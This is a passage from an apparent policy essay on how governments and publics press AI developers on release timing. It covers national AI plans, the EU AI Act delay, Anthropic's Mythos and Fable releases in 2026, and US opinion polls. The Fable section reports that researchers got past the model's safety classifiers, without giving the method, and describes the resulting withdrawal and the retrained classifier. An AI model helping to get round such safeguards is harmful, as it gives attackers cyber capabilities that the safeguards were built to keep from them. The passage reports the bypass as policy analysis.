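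A country that acts alone may also wait longer. Denmark dropped the AstraZeneca vaccine for good on 14 April, although the EMA still recommended it. A joint AI project could likewise let a doubtful member keep a newly released system out of its own hospitals. That might persuade the member not to block the release, but it would not protect its citizens from harm that crossed the border.

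## Government plans that count on AI for growth and science

The governments that pressed the EMA in 2020 wanted one product and knew what it did. They want much more from AI, and many of them have said so in writing. American, British and EU documents cover four of the nine countries that would found MacAskill's joint project (the United States, the United Kingdom and, through the EU, Germany and the Netherlands). Many of the countries that would only buy access to the project's models said what they want from AI at two meetings in 2026, a summit in New Delhi and a United Nations (UN) dialogue in Geneva.

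### Promises and dates

In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House promised new drugs, materials and ways to harness energy, which it compared to an industrial revolution. It gave no figure for growth, but it wanted officials to measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks in fields such as healthcare and farming, which suggests that the government was unsure how large the effect would be. Its most concrete request was that federal agencies give access to frontier language models to every employee whose work could benefit from them.

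In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to demonstrate a working AI platform for at least one of them.

The order has no target for scientific output, but a Department of Energy press release from the same day, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), gives the aim of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Doubling in ten years means growth of 7.2 percent a year, but the department did not explain how it would measure productivity or impact. If the whole programme ran six months late, science would be 1.93 times as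 productive after ten years instead of twice as productive, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 contains 50 actions to raise growth and living standards and to transform public services. At its launch, ministers cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity by up to 1.5 percentage points a year, and they valued this gain at up to £47 billion a year on average over a decade. The follow-up to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) reports that the country's computing capacity for AI rose from 2 to 21 exaflops in a year, with a target of 420 by 2030. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The National Health Service now uses AI for a third of its chest X-rays, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

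The EU's Apply AI strategy of October 2025 mainly aims to get companies and public bodies to use AI. According to *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), a briefing from Luxembourg's innovation agency, Luxinnovation, 13.5 percent of EU businesses do so. A companion strategy for science promises to double the EU's yearly spending on AI research to more than €3 billion, according to DZS's *European Commission Accelerates AI Development*. The EU controls its own spending, so this promise is safer than the American one, which depends on how many discoveries scientists make.

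At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed a declaration calling for all countries to be able to develop and use AI for their citizens, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the declaration's principles as voluntary.

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Geneva dialogue in July. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, spoke jointly with China and complained that many of its members lack the connections, skills and expertise to benefit from AI. The South Centre, a policy organisation set up by developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). CADE also reported that some civil-society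 groups wanted a "CERN for AI" that would give researchers in poorer countries computing power.

### Whether governments need the next model sooner

The White House thinks slow adoption, especially in large organisations, limits AI's benefits more than any shortage of models does. It singles out healthcare, where it blames distrust of the technology, complicated rules and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. The EU presumably has a similar problem if only about one in seven of its businesses uses AI. Better models also do little for clinics without reliable internet.

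A hospital that has not yet adopted last year's system would lose little if the next one arrived six months late. So while the plans are strong evidence that governments want AI's benefits, they are weaker evidence that governments would object to delaying the newest model's release. Longer testing might bring some benefits sooner, if hospitals are holding back because nobody can tell them how reliable the systems are.

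Scientists are the clearest exception. CDO Magazine reports that users of the Genesis platform will use frontier models through a "Model Access Gateway", and the Department of Energy expects to draw on about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff. A physicist who uses such a model every day would have a good idea of what a newer one could do for her.

Adoption may also become less of an obstacle as AI improves, because a much more capable system could do some of the work of fitting itself into a hospital's routines. The wait for release would then make up more of the total delay, and governments would have more reason to complain about it.

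### Reasons that depend on rivals

The White House justifies its AI plans mainly by rivalry with other countries. Its plan begins with a "race to achieve global dominance", and Trump's order compares Genesis to the Manhattan Project. But both documents also mention drugs, energy or scientific discovery, which would be just as valuable if no other country had AI.

British ministers have been less consistent. Peter Kyle (2025) urged speed by recalling how American chipmakers outpaced the Soviet engineers who copied them. Liz Kendall, his successor as technology minister, later said Britain "shouldn't try to outrun the US or China" on data centres, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*. Her government still wanted 20 times as much computing capacity by 2030, so its demand for AI does not seem to depend on winning a race.

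| Reason for wanting AI quickly | Who gives it | If one developer had no rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Global dominance and control of standards | United States | Would disappear |
| Competitiveness of domestic industry | EU | Would partly remain |
| Less dependence on foreign suppliers | EU, Britain, South Centre | Would probably grow |
| New drugs, materials and energy | United States | Would remain |
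| Living standards and public services | Britain | Would remain |
| Development and shared benefits | New Delhi signatories, Group of 77 | Would remain |

Even if an AI developer had no rivals, some competitive pressure for early release would remain, because the companies that use AI would still compete with each other. A German carmaker would want the developer's newest system before a Korean carmaker got it, and each would ask its own government for help. If both countries were founding members of a joint AI project, their governments could therefore press it to release early because of their rivalry with each other. Releasing to every member on the same day would reduce this pressure, as it did for vaccines in the EU.

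Some governments fear depending on an AI supplier. In a speech on AI, Kendall warned that five companies controlled 70 percent of the world's computing power for AI, up from about 60 percent a year earlier. The South Centre fears that developing countries will come to rely on outside systems, some of them trained on those countries' own data. Both worries would be worse if there were only one developer. Governments that fear dependence seem more likely to ask for a vote or a copy of the model than for an earlier release, but a copy might be the more dangerous concession.

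The White House's AI export policy is harder to classify because it responds to both foreign demand and competition with China. The White House wants the United States to sell chips, models and software to its allies, because otherwise these countries would "turn to our rivals". They would want AI just as much without China, but the United States would have much less reason to hurry to supply them. Intelsat was similar, since the American government wanted to reach developing countries before communism spread there.

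Governments' published reasons also may not reflect their motives. Officials choose arguments that will persuade, and talk of a race may help fund laboratories they would want anyway. The share of each plan devoted to rivals is therefore weak evidence of how much demand would remain without them, and Britain's decision to keep its computing target is better evidence.

### The EU postpones its safety rules

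The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates what it calls high-risk systems, such as those that analyse CVs, mark school exams or assess loan applications. Companies must manage the risks, keep records and arrange for human oversight. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027 (Euronews, 2025). Under the proposal, the duties could have begun earlier if the Commission found the technical standards ready. The European Parliament and national ministers dropped this condition and adopted fixed dates in June 2026. According to Leaseurope, the trade association for leasing companies, stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and systems built into products have until 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley says the change took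 effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

The main argument for the delay was that companies still lacked the standards that would tell them how to comply, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that companies had worried about the August date for the same reason. The complaint is reasonable, because a company that wants to obey a rule about data quality needs to know what quality the regulator will accept.

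However, the missing standards did not force the EU to postpone the duties. It could in principle have kept new high-risk systems off the market until the standards existed. Instead, it let companies sell and use them without the duties, so the people the systems assess bear the harm from the delay. A job applicant whom software wrongly rejects in early 2027 will probably never learn that a human should have been overseeing it, while the companies knew exactly what the deadline would cost them and could organise. The unseen victims here are people left without a safety rule, whereas with medicines they are usually people waiting for a treatment.

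Competitiveness also played a part. The postponement was part of the EU's programme to simplify regulation, and the Commission had launched Apply AI, a strategy to make European industry more competitive, six weeks before proposing it. Lewis Silkin (2025) noted that the strategy focused on getting people to use AI and proposed no new AI laws. Competition with American and Chinese companies probably made the Commission more willing to listen. But the standards would have been late without those competitors, and companies would still have disliked the cost of complying. Some delay therefore seems likely even if Europe had not feared rivals, though perhaps it would have been shorter or ended when the standards were ready.

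If a joint project's safety tests were not ready by a promised release date, it could face the same choice between postponing the release and postponing the tests. The EU's decision is a discouraging precedent, although a frontier system might frighten governments more than software for sorting CVs did.

### Promises that governments missed

The AI Act's original date is the clearest broken promise in these plans. The EU had set the date in law but then changed the law, so nobody was penalized for missing it. The promise was about safety, which suggests that a joint project's owners could drop a promised testing period as easily as a promised benefit.

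Britain's promises about benefits have not been very binding either, and the main consequence of falling short seems to have been criticism from commentators. After a year, the government had met 38 of its 50 commitments and, according to Lewis Silkin, only half of those on regulation. Some of the other 12 may not have been due yet. The government marked the anniversary with a week of announcements and a new dashboard. Lewis Silkin gave the government "a solid C", and Hersey (2026), in *In UK’s plan for AI-fueled growth, real progress on regulation is hard*, found the least progress on regulation. In *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, Li, a professor at Bayes Business School, described the official response as a "predictable flurry of reassurance".

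The Genesis deadline was almost impossible to break because Trump's order told the energy secretary only to "seek to demonstrate" the platform, and only if money was available. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the order could not itself provide new funding or legal powers. On 24 June 2026, two months before the deadline, NNSA (2026), the US nuclear weapons agency, announced an experimental flight vehicle called Aires Tide and described it as the platform's first tangible demonstration. The order's vague wording left the government largely free to decide whether the vehicle met the requirement.

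The need for funding may put more pressure on Genesis than its deadlines do. By November, its director, Darío Gil, had been asking Congress for more money for months (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*). He also had to deny that his office was taking money from other research (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). NASA was in a similar position when it declared the Shuttle operational. Gil has an obvious reason to show Congress results quickly, though there is no sign that he has cut safety work to do so.

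The AI plans have no enforcement mechanism like the FDA's fees, so a government could probably miss its growth forecast because of a developer's delay without much trouble. Disappointing people who already use AI might be harder. If radiologists in hundreds of hospitals depended on one developer's system and knew that a better version was in testing, they would be more likely to complain about a delay than voters who had missed a fraction of a percentage point of growth.

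### Governments that want limits

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He urged other countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to secure a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He had announced a plan for a global agreement in September, when he presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026).

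The compact would have four parts. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should check how developers manage those risks. Finally, AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and be kept from people who would misuse it.

Burnham had expert support from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The government had also put another £500 million into work that included testing frontier AI and defending public services against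 cyberattacks.

Burnham supported stricter control of AI while his health service was waiting for more of it. In the same statement, he said he hoped AI would transform healthcare, create good jobs and drive growth, and he gave a new cabinet committee the job of pursuing AI's opportunities as well as managing its risks. None of the compact's four parts sets a minimum testing period before release, though independent checks could delay a model if they found a problem.

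Governments that are keen on AI also limit it. The law that postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI also banned some further uses of AI and gave the Commission's AI Office more power to enforce the rules, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The White House wants tighter export controls on chips and more research into why AI systems behave as they do. The Genesis order restricts access by requiring strict vetting of outside users. Without rivals, the export controls would lose much of their purpose, but the reasons for vetting users and studying the systems would remain.

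Rivalry may also explain why Britain has not gone further in regulating AI alone. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham's government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. A country that acts first risks losing investment to countries with looser rules. That risk would be much smaller in a joint project without competitors, where a cautious government could also delay a release more directly, by voting against it.

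## Claude Mythos and Fable in 2026

Several governments tried to influence the release of a frontier model in 2026, although none had a vote on any release. In April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit flaws in software better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic kept it from the public because criminals and hostile states could use it to break into computer systems. European governments asked for access. In June Anthropic released a version with safeguards to everyone, but switched it off three days later because of an order from the US government.

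For a few months Anthropic was close to having no competitors in cyber capabilities. It called Mythos Preview "far ahead of any other AI model" in that field, according to The Next Web's *Europe's finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*. But in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have equally strong models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Some of the people who asked for Mythos therefore wanted it mainly to prepare for those models.

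### A model for about 50 organisations

On 7 April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 outside organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that they would use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic had no plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, though it hoped to offer equally capable models widely once it had better safeguards. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

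The American government was also seeking wider access to Mythos when officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). The National Security Agency was using the model by early May.

At the end of April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving Mythos to about 70 more organisations, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* (Lowenkron and Anderson) cites a newspaper report that officials worried Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without affecting the government's own use. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). Officials also had security concerns, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's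 plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

Demand for a system does not always create pressure to release it widely, because users who already have access can have good reasons to keep others out. More users may mean slower service, and an advantage is worth less once others share it. In a joint project, a member state that got a system early might vote against extending access to the other members.

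### What European officials wanted

Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, was among the first European institutions to ask for Mythos. Its president, Joachim Nagel, said on 21 April that all relevant institutions should have such technology "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). On 29 April its chief banking supervisor, Michael Theurer, told Becker of Reuters that the European Commission and European governments should officially ask Anthropic or the United States to share the model. Euro-area finance ministers discussed the matter in Brussels on 4 May.

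European officials talked mostly about defence. Carlos Cuerpo, Spain's economy minister, wanted to "ensure our companies have access to these models" so they could protect themselves, according to The Star's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences*. Luis de Guindos, vice-president of the European Central Bank, was concerned about payment systems. Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, wanted companies to be able to do "cyber resiliency testing", according to The Star's *EU in talks with Anthropic to get banks tested for Mythos flaws*.

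Nagel had a different worry when he spoke of "competitive distortions", that European firms would fall behind American ones. JPMorgan Chase had the model, but its European competitors did not. Large American banks were already hurrying to fix thousands of flaws, and Japan was getting access, according to Startmag's *Why European banks fear Claude Mythos from Anthropic*.

The desire for AI's benefits came a distant third. Kyriakos Pierrakakis, who chaired the ministers' meeting, called AI "a significant opportunity, productivity wise, economic growth wise", but he was speaking about AI in general and immediately turned to security. Nobody at the meeting seems to have argued that Europe needed Mythos for economic growth.

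The demand for defence would probably be weaker if there were only one developer. A bank has much less to fear from a model that no attacker can obtain, and Theurer's banks feared Mythos partly because others might soon have something like it. But a single developer's model could leak. A small group of unauthorised users in an online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Competition between banks, like competition between carmakers, would also continue with only one developer.

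One senior EU official said governments were hearing only rumours about the model. Seeing that American banks could run a test and theirs could not was enough to make ministers complain, even though they didn't know what the test would have found. Britain's early vaccinations had prompted similar complaints from German ministers in 2020.

Their loss may also have been smaller than it looked. Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 flaws in Firefox, and everyone who updates the browser gets those fixes, including European banks. Access mattered more for the banks' own programs, some of them decades old, which nobody else would check.

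Officials who worked on cybersecurity sounded calmer than the finance ministers. At a European Parliament hearing on 6 May, Hans de Vries, a former board member of the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, said companies were already repairing flaws with less sophisticated models. Despina Spanou of the European Commission told members not to forget the basics. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that six of the 27 member states had still not passed an important EU cybersecurity directive into national law.

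The ministers wanted Anthropic to add their countries' companies to its list, which it could do without releasing the model to the public. Dombrovskis even defended the tight control of Mythos as a response to the risk of misuse.

### OpenAI's offer and ENISA's wait

In May OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, offered the European Commission access to a new model that could also find software flaws. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, said the aim was to ensure European institutions and utilities were "properly defended". Anthropic had just turned down an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because it came at short notice.

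Late that month Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access to Mythos. The timing suggests that OpenAI's offer influenced the proposal, but there are other explanations. European officials had been lobbying for weeks, and from 2 August the Commission would have the power to demand access to AI models. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had said publicly that it would use this power if necessary. Anthropic had also wanted to admit more organisations since April, and on 2 June it announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and South Korea among those countries.

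ENISA could not start using the model straight away because the two sides still had to agree on how it would do so securely, Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The American order in June then interrupted the talks, and ENISA began testing only around September, about three months after the offer. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, reportedly did not get the newer version either.

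The EU waited four months after the ministers' meeting for access. Regnier credited "constructive collaboration" for the access, and there is no sign that the Commission had to use its new powers. A developer under pressure could offer access early and then spend months agreeing the terms, which would give it more time for testing. That tactic would work less well with a member state that could vote on its budget.

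### Fable's three days

Anthropic said on 2 June that a general release of models as strong as Mythos would need safeguards that, as far as it knew, no AI developer had yet built. A week later it made such a model, Claude Fable 5, generally available. Fable had the same underlying model as the more restricted Claude Mythos 5, but smaller AI systems called classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model answered instead.

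The two announcements do not quite contradict each other. On 2 June Anthropic had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, whereas Fable's were strong but crude and blocked many harmless requests. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on the safeguards in the month before the launch, and outside testers, including British and American government bodies, had helped look for weaknesses. Still, Anthropic had changed its position quickly, since in April it had no plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It also had a commercial reason to launch, because it was racing OpenAI to list on the stock market. European ministers had asked for access to Mythos for defence, so a public model that refused most cybersecurity work did little for them.

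On 11 June Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, was on a call with White House officials about something else when he mentioned that Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that the officials sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reported that at least five other companies also called the administration.

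The next day officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but it refused. At 5:21 p.m. the company received an order from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without government approval, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It also said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair process set out in law.

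### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, and several days later the administration had not commented on its reasons, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the fullest public account in a social media post. He wrote that a trusted partner had found the bypass, that the government had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government issued the order reluctantly when Amodei refused. Anthropic maintained that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could do the same things without a bypass.

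Officials had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. They had approved 111 additional organisations for Mythos, then learned that the company had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post account summarised by Herrera and Nolan. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also mentions a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the bypass. Anthropic said officials had never raised this suspicion with the company.

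Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk". Sacks denied that the dispute influenced the order. But an unnamed source who knew the government's thinking complained to Axios of Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if the company had paused access itself.

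Experts disagreed about how serious the problem was. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's response was far out of proportion. Others suspected that Anthropic had been reckless to release Fable at all (Fortune, 2026).

Amazon's discovery probably prompted the order, but it doesn't explain why the order targeted foreigners. An American criminal could use a bypass as easily as a foreign criminal could, so a ban on foreigners is an odd remedy for weak safeguards. The ban makes more sense if officials were worried about China, or if export law was the quickest tool they had. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the order stood on "very shaky legal ground."

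### Complaints from customers and allies

Customers complained two days after the order, when more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives wrote to the government asking it to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by 16 June the letter had more than 125 signatories, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security. They wrote that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". They also used the China argument against the ban, pointing out that Chinese models anyone can download were only months behind the best American ones, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

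On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick 12 questions and asked for answers by 26 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, and what would have to happen before the public regained access.

Foreign politicians complained more about who had removed the model than about losing it. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, pointed out that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable. His was one of the few complaints about losing benefits other than security. Hospital staff could have used Fable for at most three days, so they had much less time to grow attached to it than the people who protested the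 loss of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The G7 met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the members other than the United States were "quite annoyed and upset". Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported that some of their representatives talked to Lutnick at the opening dinner about a plan to give "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models. Europeans lobbied to count as trusted partners, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), so they were again asking for restricted access, this time from a government instead of a company.

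President Macron of France led the effort. He argued that sharing Mythos was in America's interest, because nobody would buy American AI if it might be shut off at any moment. Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that von der Leyen was more diplomatic and praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly. The leaders' joint statement asked officials to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Macron said only that he expected progress in the coming weeks.

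Macron's argument was a threat to buy AI elsewhere. If there were only one developer, its customers could not make that threat, though they could try to build their own models. Several European politicians called for "sovereign AI", meaning models and computers under their own countries' control, but building these takes years.

### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", but Fable remained offline. Albergotti and Smith (2026) report in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the partners were more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. The allies had asked at the summit to be trusted partners, but the list did not include them.

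The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This was reasonable if the government cared mainly about who used the model, since it could approve a hundred American institutions by name but not the public. On the same day, OpenAI said it would limit its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners for a few weeks, also at the government's request (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

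The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations for the time being.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the model was slightly less useful when users regained access to it. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models, including one from China, identified the same flaws that Fable had found for Amazon's researchers.

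Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, lend them staff and computing power for testing, and tell them quickly about serious bypasses. It began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating the severity of bypasses. The scale would be based on how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could learn it.

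### Why the government changed its mind

The simplest explanation for why officials lifted the restrictions is that Anthropic fixed the problem. Officials had told the company they would lift them once it dealt with their concerns, and they did so when the new classifier was ready. This explanation is less convincing if the bypass never added much danger. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre found both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. If so, the new classifier cannot have reduced the danger by much, though it did give officials a reason they could cite for lifting the restrictions.

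The government also settled for less than it had reportedly wanted. According to press accounts, officials in mid-June were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts say is impossible for any current model. They later accepted a fix for one bypass technique and promises of future action. Officials may have changed their position because they learned more about the technology during two weeks of talks, but they were also under pressure to reach an agreement.

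Much of that pressure came from rivalry with China. When Mythos partly returned, a Commerce Department spokesman said the department had aimed to keep America "the global leader in AI" while protecting its security. When Fable returned, Lutnick wrote of strengthening "America's leadership in AI", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Officials would say this anyway, and neither statement mentions hospitals or customers. But fear of China was a reason to issue the order as well as to end it. Without foreign rivals, the government might have been more patient about Fable's return, but it would also have had less reason to ban foreigners.

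Rivalry with OpenAI affected Anthropic more than it affected the government. An order that applied only to Anthropic could have sent its customers to competitors just as it was preparing to sell shares. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) suggests that the share sale gave Anthropic a reason to settle the dispute. A developer without competitors would probably have kept its customers through the ban, so it could have argued for longer.

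The effect of customers' and allies' demands is harder to estimate. Domestic demand may have mattered, since American defenders complained first and got Mythos back first. Lutnick wrote his letter on the day Congress had set as its deadline for answers, though that may be a coincidence. The allies' complaints seem to have achieved less, since allies got Fable back at the same time as everyone else and ENISA waited until about September for Mythos 5. Demand probably shortened the ban, but fear of losing ground to China would have been a strong reason to end it even without customers' letters.

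### Eighteen days

The episode shows only that organised complaints began within two days and that the government partly gave way after 14. It does not show that 18 days is the longest users will tolerate without a model. No vote, court or new law forced the government to lift the order, so the ban might have lasted another month.

Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were still available, so most people could carry on with slightly weaker tools. This made the delay easier to bear than others might be. A developer without competitors could also soften a delay by keeping its previous model available. But the order had no end date and no published test for lifting it, which made the delay harder to bear. Six more months of testing with a known end date might provoke less anger than a ban of unknown length.

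Anthropic had earlier kept models of this strength from the public for nine weeks, from 7 April to 9 June. Governments and banks asked to join the access list, but the general public seems to have protested little. When Anthropic withdrew Fable, customers, politicians and security experts complained within a weekend, partly because they objected to how the government had acted. But people are also more likely to notice losing something they had used than never having had it, so a developer that wants more time for testing would probably find it easier to delay a release than to withdraw a system afterwards.

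Withdrawing Fable was at least technically easy. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to it, and the company cut them all off within five hours because the model ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled.

### Restricted access as an answer to demand

Anthropic and the US government both used restricted access to satisfy some of the people who wanted Mythos without giving it to everyone:

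| Date in 2026 | Outside users of Anthropic's strongest models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations (Mythos Preview) |
| 2 June | About 150 more offered access, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public (Fable 5) and selected partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | Nobody (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) |
| 26 June | More than 100 American institutions (Mythos 5) |
| 1 July | The public again (Fable 5); approved American organisations (Mythos 5) |
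| About September | ENISA also testing Mythos 5 |

Restricted access worked fairly well in the spring. A bank that wants to check its own software does not need the public to have the same tool, and would probably prefer that the public not have it, so restricted access suits defence particularly well. It would suit medicine less, because a health minister who wants shorter queues needs the system in every hospital.

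The list was also hard to keep short. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools, so even 200 partners would be no more than about 0.1 percent of them. But Anthropic said the main bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to checking, reporting and fixing them, and more partners would find more flaws for the same overworked maintainers. Somebody also had to vouch for each new partner's security and foreign connections. The government's trust in Anthropic suffered most when the list grew without government approval.

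If a joint project gave only selected users access to its system, its members would have the same arguments over who should get access. The United States could put American institutions first because it had legal power over the developer, but the project's nine founding governments would each have their own hospitals and banks to propose.

In October, Anthropic made restricted access permanent, with three tiers that security professionals could apply for. Rejected applicants can at least ask which requirement they failed to meet, which European finance ministers could not do in May, when Anthropic granted access by invitation.

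## What the public says about the pace of AI and what it does

Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, even though about half of them now use it. The wider public may want something different from the small groups that knew what they were missing and protested. Customers protested within two days when the US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable in June 2026, and AIDS patients once tried to shut down the FDA to get drugs sooner.

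### Polls on the pace of AI

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8 percent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said "too quickly".

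Other pollsters got similar answers. In February, 63 percent of adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent said too fast and 2 percent said too slow.

Questions about pace might exaggerate the public's worries, so it helps to look at more general questions too. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that drew their respondents at random instead of letting anyone sign up:

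| Survey | Adults | Dates in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 1,397 | 19–23 March | 55% expect AI to do more harm than good, 34% more good than harm |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 3,270 | 4–11 May | 9% chose the positive answer |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 | 16 June–19 July | More negative than positive |
| Pew | 3,488 | 22–28 June | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned |
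| Ipsos | 2,545 | 9–13 October | 17% call AI "extremely bad" for society, 2% "extremely good" |

In all five surveys, more people were negative than positive, but the wording greatly changed the size of the gap. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37 percent did, which left few in the positive group.

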